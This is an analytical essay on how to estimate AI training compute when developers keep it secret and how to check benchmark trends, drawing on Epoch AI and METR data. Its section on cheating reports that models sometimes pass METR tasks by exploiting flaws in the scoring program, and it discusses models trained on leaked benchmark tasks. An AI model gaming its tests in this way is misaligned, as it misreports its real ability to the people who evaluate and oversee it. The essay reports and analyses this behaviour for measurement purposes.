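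## Handling training compute that is undisclosed or only partly counted

The largest AI developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their models, so most recent entries in a compute series are outside estimates. Errors in individual estimates usually distort a trend only slightly, but missing estimates can distort it much more because they tend to be for the newest and probably the largest models. The usual figure also covers only a model's final training run, and final runs seem to account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute.

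### Estimating compute from outside

Analysts prefer to count operations when they know a model's size and the amount of training data. For a language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on every piece of text, the usual formula is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in training, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

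Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, estimates the training compute of the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens, and adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ if $N$ includes all 213 million parameters, which is too high because about 62 million of them belong to look-up tables that need almost no computation. Excluding those gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Similarly, for a model that activates only some of its parameters on each token, $N$ should count only the active ones.

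The second method, OpenAI's fallback from 2018, multiplies the number of chips by training time, peak speed and utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach). OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, and 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²². Other unknowns can matter more. The numerical precision used to train MedBERT, a medical language model, wasn't reported, and it could change the estimate by a factor of four.

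Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its training compute estimates. These extend a factor of 3 either way when it is confident, 10 when an important detail is ambiguous, and 31 when it has to guess at things like training time and hardware, as with GPT-4.

In its 2022 analysis, Epoch AI allowed for less error than this. It multiplied each estimate by a random factor between a half and two before refitting the trend, because the two methods had differed by about that much on the few papers where it tried both. Random errors of this size hardly affect the slope, since models from the same year can differ by two or three OOM. An error that drifts over time does bias the slope, and drawing each model's error independently won't reveal it. If utilisation rose from 30% to 50% over five years while analysts assumed 30% throughout, they would understate growth by 0.04 OOM a year.

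When neither method is possible, analysts sometimes estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then use the curve to find the compute that matches another model's scores. Epoch AI tested this by hiding known values and found an average error of 2.2x, with a 90% interval from 1.1x to 5.0x. For the language model DeepSeek-V2, the method estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

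A compute figure inferred from benchmark scores is a measure of capability expressed in FLOP. If later models get more out of each FLOP, the method will overestimate their training compute, so Epoch AI declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also didn't apply it to reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on computation after training. The method underestimates compute for large models with disappointing scores. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

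### How secrecy flattens a trend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training runs of four successive years used 10^24.0, 10^24.7, 10^25.4 and 10^26.1 FLOP. Compute then grew by 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 5x. If the last developer keeps its figure secret, and the largest disclosed run that year used 10^25.4 FLOP, a line fitted to the largest disclosed runs rises by only 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1x, which is 30% less growth in OOM terms.

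The size of the error depends on when the secret run took place. If the value used for year $t$ is $d$ OOM too low, the slope changes by

$$\Delta b = -\,d\,\frac{t-\bar t}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date. In the example $d$ is 0.7, the last year is 1.5 years after the average and the sum is 5, which gives −0.21. Secrecy in the second year would have the opposite effect: with 24.0 in place of 24.7, the slope rises to 0.77. In a ten-year series, one secret at the end lowers the slope by only 0.04. But secrecy tends to last. If the frontier stays hidden for a fifth year and the best disclosed model is still at 25.4, the measured growth falls to 0.35 OOM a year, or 2.2x.

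Statisticians call this selective missingness, because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. As with a selection rule, it distorts the slope of the trend line only if it changes over time. The error comes from increasing secrecy and from replacing an undisclosed model with a smaller one, which happens automatically under a rule such as "the ten largest models with known compute". Leaving out the fourth year would have given the correct 0.70, but only because growth in this example was steady.

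Data on smaller models are also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that these models are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. This gap mainly affects trends measured across the whole field.

### What the public estimates cover

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It had no numerical estimate for eight of them. It had high-precision estimates for nine of the other 25, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

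| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis | Precision or plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Average error of the method is 2.2x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Company remarks about cost | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
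| o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Performance and the developer's resources | Probably above 10²⁵ |

The last row is little help in fitting a trend, because 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 50 times less than the estimate for Grok-3.

Coverage of 2026 looks worse. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Growth of 5x a year would have raised the record more than sixfold in those 14 months, to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic released several flagship models in that time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but none displaced Grok 4. We can't tell from the public record whether they all used less compute or whether at least one used more and nobody outside the companies could estimate it.

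Epoch AI's dashboard shows a 10,000-fold rise since 2020, which suggests the same gap. Growth of 5x a year would have reached that level by autumn 2025 and about 60,000-fold by November 2026. The 10,000-fold figure is round, but the published trend is probably based mainly on models released before 2026.

### What a final-run figure leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the final run's training compute would omit the compute used for failed runs, small experiments, synthetic training data, models the developer never releases, and inference for users.

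A training compute figure may or may not include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) separately from its main compute figure, so how post-training is counted can depend on how developers describe it.

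Leaving out post-training compute used to make little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models once used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it in eight months, and a series that left it out would then miss half of the final run's compute. Epoch AI didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year.

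The best evidence on experiments and the other hidden costs comes from company accounts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the share of each company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute that went to the final training runs of its released models. The estimated shares were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

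The MiniMax share is uncertain because about 40% of the company's training cost comes from one video model, which might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Removing MiniMax's video models from the training cost, but not from total R&D spending, lowers the share to 12.2%. The shares also measure spending, and final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

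If final runs take a fraction $s$ of total R&D compute $R$, then $C = sR$ and

$$\text{growth of } C = \text{growth of } R + \text{growth of } s$$

with all three in OOM a year. A final-run series gives the right growth rate for research compute only while $s$ stays constant. Three shares, each from a single period, can't show whether it does.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded in September that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The comparison is between final training runs, and Epoch AI described the exact numbers as uncertain. The result broke a pattern in which each whole-numbered GPT generation had used around 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put the compute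 needed to continue that pattern at 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone.

Epoch AI attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models, which made extra post-training unusually productive. The methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, though this estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, when Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding.

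Total research compute probably rose. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if GPT-5 had cost as much to train as GPT-4.5, its share of the annual R&D compute budget would have been 44% smaller.

GPT-5 raised the capability frontier, but its effect on a compute series depends on which models the series includes. A series of OpenAI's flagship models dips at GPT-5. A series of models that set compute records doesn't change, because GPT-5 isn't in it. A series of the five largest models can keep rising because of other developers' training runs.

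The largest models and the most capable ones differ in other cases besides this pair. Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. For a model at the end of that period, a threefold increase is 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.70 for the largest language models.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in the September 2026 record, which doesn't show whether GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

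### Filling the gaps

An analyst who suspects a hidden training run can handle it in several ways. Each gives a different growth estimate for the invented four-year series, whose true growth is 0.70 OOM a year.

| Treatment of the fourth year | Value used | OOM a year | Factor a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the largest disclosed model | 25.4 | 0.49 | 3.1 | No hidden run was larger |
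| Leave the year out | None | 0.70 | 5.0 | The earlier trend continued |
| Set bounds | 25.4 to 26.5 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 3.1 to 6.6 | The run was at least as large as the disclosed one and within the developer's means |
| Impute 26.1, with a 2.2x error either way | 25.8 to 26.4 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 4.0 to 6.3 | The proxy is right on average |
| Treat the run as censored | Above 25.4 | 0.70 | 5.0 | The run was larger, and the trend kept its shape |

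Bounds need the fewest assumptions, but they can be very wide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 21 times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI also needs those chips for experiments and users, so any final training run was almost certainly much smaller. A tighter bound requires knowing the size of the cluster used and the length of the run.

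Imputation from spending turns dollars into chip-hours and chip-hours into FLOP:

$$C = \frac{\text{dollars}}{\text{price per chip-hour}} \times 3600 \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The illustrative $200 million of pre-training on GPT-4.5 would buy between 7.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming H100s cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and run at 30 to 50% of their 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The estimate from benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is just below that range. An analyst who knew only the total R&D budget would also have to assume what share of it went to the final run. Shares between 9.6% and 22.6% would widen the range from a factor of 3.3 between its ends to nearly 8.

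Reinforcement learning complicates the conversion further. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for it in their main text (and 1 to 10% in their appendix), against 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800 chips in their calculation. The same money therefore buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

A censored value is one that analysts know only to lie beyond some limit. Instead of inventing a number for it, they choose the trend line $a + bt$ and the scatter $\sigma$ that maximise

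$$\prod_{\text{known}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y_i-a-bt_i}{\sigma}\right)\;\prod_{\text{hidden}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell_j-a-bt_j}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the logarithm of a known compute figure and $\ell_j$ is the lower limit for a hidden one. The functions $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. Each hidden run then counts in favour of lines that pass above its limit. In the example, the three known points lie on a line that reaches 26.1 in the fourth year, well above 25.4, so the fit returns 0.70.

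The censored fit would also return 0.70 if growth had nearly stopped. If the hidden run was really 25.5, the true four-year slope would be 0.52, but the lower limit of 25.4 would still be correct and nothing in the known data would pull the line down. A censored fit therefore can't detect a slowdown that occurs only in models with undisclosed compute. The lower limit may also be wrong. For example, anyone who assumed that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 would have set it too high. An upper limit based on the developer's hardware helps only if it is tight.

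An analyst should therefore publish the trend both with and without the imputed models, and say which method produced each imputed value. In the example, a reader who sees both 0.49 and 0.70 can tell that nearly a third of the estimated growth depends on one undisclosed run. If the trend is being used to compare compute with capability, the version with imputed models should include only values estimated from hardware or spending.

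### Chips, power and spending as substitutes

Some analysts avoid the problem of secret training runs by tracking developers' resources. Chip sales data has the broadest coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

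The leading labs have only a minority of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Chip ownership is also a poor measure of use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google divides its own among Google DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers make them longer or give them a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027.

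Researchers can track a single developer's compute through its power capacity and spending. Epoch AI, for example, takes OpenAI's disclosed power capacity and reported cloud spending and converts each into H100-equivalents.

| OpenAI series | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending over the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4x | 0.38 |
| Power capacity at year-end | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2x | 0.50 |
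| H100-equivalents from spending, year-end | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2x | 0.51 |
| H100-equivalents from power, year-end | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5x | 0.66 |

The two converted estimates for the end of 2025 are only 6% apart, but one implies growth of 3.2x over the year and the other 4.5x, because their starting points differ more. The 2024 intervals overlap (297,000 to 773,000 for spending and 276,000 to 485,000 for power), so the estimates don't contradict each other, but they are too imprecise to establish a growth rate from two years of data.

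Raw power data understate compute growth when new chips do more work per watt, and raw spending data understate it when computation gets cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as purchases shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Adjusting spending for price at a constant annual rate would therefore put some of the compute growth in the wrong year.

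The two proxies conflict for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips, different accounting or bias in the power figure, which is a competitor's estimate, could each explain part of the discrepancy.

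Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) covers five American developers and no Chinese ones, and Epoch AI considers its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain. The totals combine research, training and inference, so a developer's total could triple without its largest training run getting any bigger.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a longer series of OpenAI's R&D compute, from 2018 to 2025. They took spending from the organisation's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, excluded inference, and converted the dollars to FLOP, which they acknowledge involved guesswork about chips, utilisation and prices. Their series reflects research compute more closely than a fleet total does, and it includes the experiments that final-run figures omit. But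 their main forecasting model assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. Training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in a year when R&D spending rose, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

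## Checking the tasks and test conditions behind a benchmark trend

A capability series depends on its tasks, much as a compute series depends on its models. The trend can steepen because models improved, or because testers added different tasks, changed the software that runs them, or marked the answers differently. METR's time horizon shows these effects unusually well because METR publishes its task data and has measured some models twice under different conditions. The series also matters because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best available basis for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

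### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues measured the length of each task in METR's suite by having people with relevant expertise attempt it for up to eight hours, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A model's horizon is the task length at which the logistic curve fitted to its results crosses a 50% success rate.

The fitted curve can cross 50% at a task length where the model's actual success rate isn't 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours. A logistic curve can't easily drop from 60% to zero that quickly, so those six failures pulled the whole curve down. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of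 around 4 hrs 49*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours.

*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. In the replies, a METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader got a similar trend from local regressions, which assume no overall shape. The employee attributed the exponential growth to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each extra percentage point therefore multiplies the horizon by about the same factor.

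That factor is large. Another reply gives raw scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On METR's first suite, the horizon doubled between the two models, from 138 minutes to 289. If all 170 tasks in that suite counted equally, the doubling came from solving eight or nine more tasks.

### Errors in the human times

Human times can be badly wrong without affecting the growth rate. Suppose that the recorded time $t'$ depends on the true time $t$ like this:

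$$t' = k\,t^{\gamma}$$

Horizons change in the same way, so $\log h' = \log k + \gamma \log h$. The constant $k$ multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the slope. The exponent $\gamma$ multiplies the slope, so the series grows too fast if $\gamma$ is above 1 and too slowly if it is below 1.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so these errors behave mostly like $k$. One possible exception is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks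 too short and cause METR to understate growth. Checking this requires data that METR hasn't published.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software fixes, probably has the opposite error. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from it, they again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time than on METR's own tasks. They think its annotators underestimated the time needed for easier fixes by more than for harder ones. Suppose the annotators recorded a 15-minute task as 5 minutes but got a 4-hour task right. A true rise in the horizon from 15 minutes to 4 hours is four doublings, but their times would show 5.6. If that rise took two years, the doubling time would appear to be 4.3 months instead of six.

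Human completion time may be an uneven measure of difficulty, even when the times are exact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

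This could account for some of the rapid growth since 2024. On the task suite METR adopted in January 2026, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), doubling every 82 days. It then doubled every 110 days, reaching 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 (November 2025). So growth was faster while models were crossing the flat stretch, as Fithian's curve would predict. The evidence is thin, though, because measuring to Opus 4.6 instead shortens the later doubling time to about 95 days.

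### How few tasks decide the recent trend

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for five of those 31 and estimates for the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite has too few tasks of that length to show where the model's success rate drops to half. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated.

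The same problem existed at shorter task lengths in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose that year from one hour to about four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Most of those tasks came from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, which includes a public description of each one. Many in that range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering problems. A developer could train on similar problems and lengthen its model's horizon with little improvement elsewhere.

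According to the post, developers have their own reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI has openly targeted these skills in its Codex coding models. The post doesn't accuse developers of doing this to improve their METR results. One of the METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks is among the top reasons people over-interpret time horizons. Like the selection rule of a compute trend, training on METR-like tasks distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. A growing emphasis on such tasks makes the series too steep as a measure of general capability.

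### Refitting with different tasks

METR's suite also contains many tasks that take people less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues checked whether these tasks determined the result by fitting the 2023 to 2025 trend without them. The fitted trend agreed with the trend since 2019.

The short tasks make human time look like a better predictor of success than it is for longer work. A reader replying to *How to game the METR plot* removed them and refitted average success against task length. Success fell at almost the same rate with each doubling of length, but length explained only 51% of the variation, down from 83%. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers that share, and that METR had built the short tasks partly to test the relationship over a wider range. Both points are correct, but current forecasts concern long tasks, where length predicts a model's success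 less well.

When METR moved from suite 1.0 to suite 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. METR published results for several models that allow a rough separation of the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software (minutes) | Old tasks, new software (minutes) | New tasks, new software (minutes) |
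|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days with the old tasks and software, every 102 days with the old tasks and new software, and every 93 days with both new. METR attributes a relatively small share of the changes to software, but for this pair of models it accounts for about half of the increase in the growth rate, mainly because GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, the old software. The effect may not be general, since the two programs gave very similar results when METR used both to run three models on the new tasks.

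METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it chose them without a rigid rule. The added long tasks made individual estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both versions of the trend start from the same estimates for those three models.

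In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. Such a correction changes a model's estimated horizon more noticeably than the trend. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year series lowers the growth rate between its endpoints by about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, which would lengthen a doubling time from 89 days to 92.

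### Cheating and the test set-up

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the horizon, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out normally gives a figure in between.

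This much uncertainty makes a recent trend hard to establish. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no progress, about two and a half doublings, or at least four and a half, depending on how its cheated runs are counted. METR did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Counting cheated runs as failures is the safest default for measuring useful work, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Analysts should at least apply the same rule to every model. If newer models cheat more often, counting their cheated runs as successes makes the trend too steep, and counting them as failures may make it too shallow.

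The test set-up can matter as much as the marking. A model taking an interactive test needs a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages its memory. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features that OpenAI designed. If a trend line combined earlier models' scores from the standard harness with Astra's score from the other, about 37 points of the apparent progress would come from the change of harness.

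The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which is the right choice for a trend in the models themselves. Someone forecasting what users will be able to do might reasonably prefer a different series, which uses the best harness available at each date, including the early ones.

### Saturated, faulty and leaked questions

Saturation flattens a trend because scores can't exceed 100%. Faulty questions flatten it earlier. If a fraction $f$ of the questions reject correct answers, and a model can really solve a share $s$ of them, its measured score is

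$$s' = (1-f)\,s$$

so every gain in ability looks smaller by the factor $1-f$. The error in points is small for a weak model and largest for a perfect one.

In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier, Tier 4, from 50 problems to 43. Some of these errors may not have affected models' scores. But if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old Tier 4 problems, and progress would have appeared to level off there.

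The correction matters much less for low scores. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, which corresponds to a true score of under 9% even in the worst case. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Comparing the old score directly with the new one gives a rise of about 93 points, which is too high by at most about four points, ignoring any change in difficulty from removing problems. Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated.

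Leaked questions usually make a benchmark trend steeper. Once questions and answers are public, later models are more likely than earlier ones to have been trained on them, which raises their scores without a matching rise in ability.

SWE-bench Verified has both faulty tests and leaked tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct solutions, and had no other way to pass the faulty tests, would score at most about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks. A memorised solution can pass a faulty test that other correct solutions fail, so a score above 84% would be a reason to suspect a leak.

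The two errors don't reliably cancel, because faulty tests hold back the best models most, while leaks help whichever models trained on the relevant data. An analyst can drop the faulty problems and rescore old results, but can't easily find out which models memorised what. Newly written or private questions are the better remedy. These problems go beyond one or two benchmarks. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that Epoch AI's November 2026 reviews found severe issues in some common ones.

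### Benchmark tasks and records of real work

Even if a benchmark's questions are sound, the models don't cheat and the set-up is fixed, its tasks may not be typical of real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that benchmark designers need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, so they select clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly expects current methods to work best in coding and mathematics, where answers can be formally checked.

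Naam compared benchmark estimates with OpenAI and Google DeepMind's published records of how often AI agents complete tasks inside the companies. The real-work horizon, meaning the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons, which were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The gap with OpenAI's figure widened from June to October.

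The conversion from ECI scores can't explain much of the 33-fold gap, so it isn't the main weakness here. A horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes is about nine hours, and METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was about four hours. The conversion therefore extends METR's measurements by little more than one doubling.

A bigger problem is that the two measures use different people's times. METR's lengths come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on issues from METR's code repositories. Outside contractors took much longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers doing familiar work, a tenfold difference would shrink the gap from 33 to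 about 3, and Google's from 41 to about 4. But a constant difference would not explain why the gap widened.

The widening depends heavily on the choice of 80% success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October 2026. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points gives rough horizons:

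| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | none |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | none |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80% success, OpenAI's real-work horizon barely moved, as Naam says. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, not far from benchmark trends. The two results differ because the curve became flatter, with success rising more on long tasks than the March curve would have predicted. These estimates are crude because each curve uses only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data.

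A flatter curve could mean that agents are unreliable on short tasks, or that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of requests were impossible to complete as written, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would stay short even as it improved on everything else. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he finds that it changes his conclusions little. But a forecast based only on the 80% horizon would miss most of the improvement in the table, while one based only on the 50% horizon would miss the unreliability that makes agents hard to leave unsupervised.

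The mix of work can also change. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running models. If researchers hand over more of the difficult work as agents improve, the average success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The success rate can also overstate ability, because apparently finished tasks can contain mistakes that people have to correct later. Nobody has published a proper comparison, which would need the same agents, a fixed mix of tasks, and completion times from the same kind of person.

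Still, the evidence supports Naam on the level of real-world performance. In the caveats on its tracker, METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an Epoch AI essay, points out that performance also varies with the kind of task. When the best models had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, they scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds.

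The evidence on growth is more mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. That suggests messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

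A METR study of Anthropic suggests another possible reply to Naam. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI can help research a lot even when it can finish only short tasks alone, since people mostly used it as an assistant. But the 1.9 figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI is built from benchmarks, so it can't settle whether benchmarks exaggerate progress. Evidence from inside the company could do more to settle this, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

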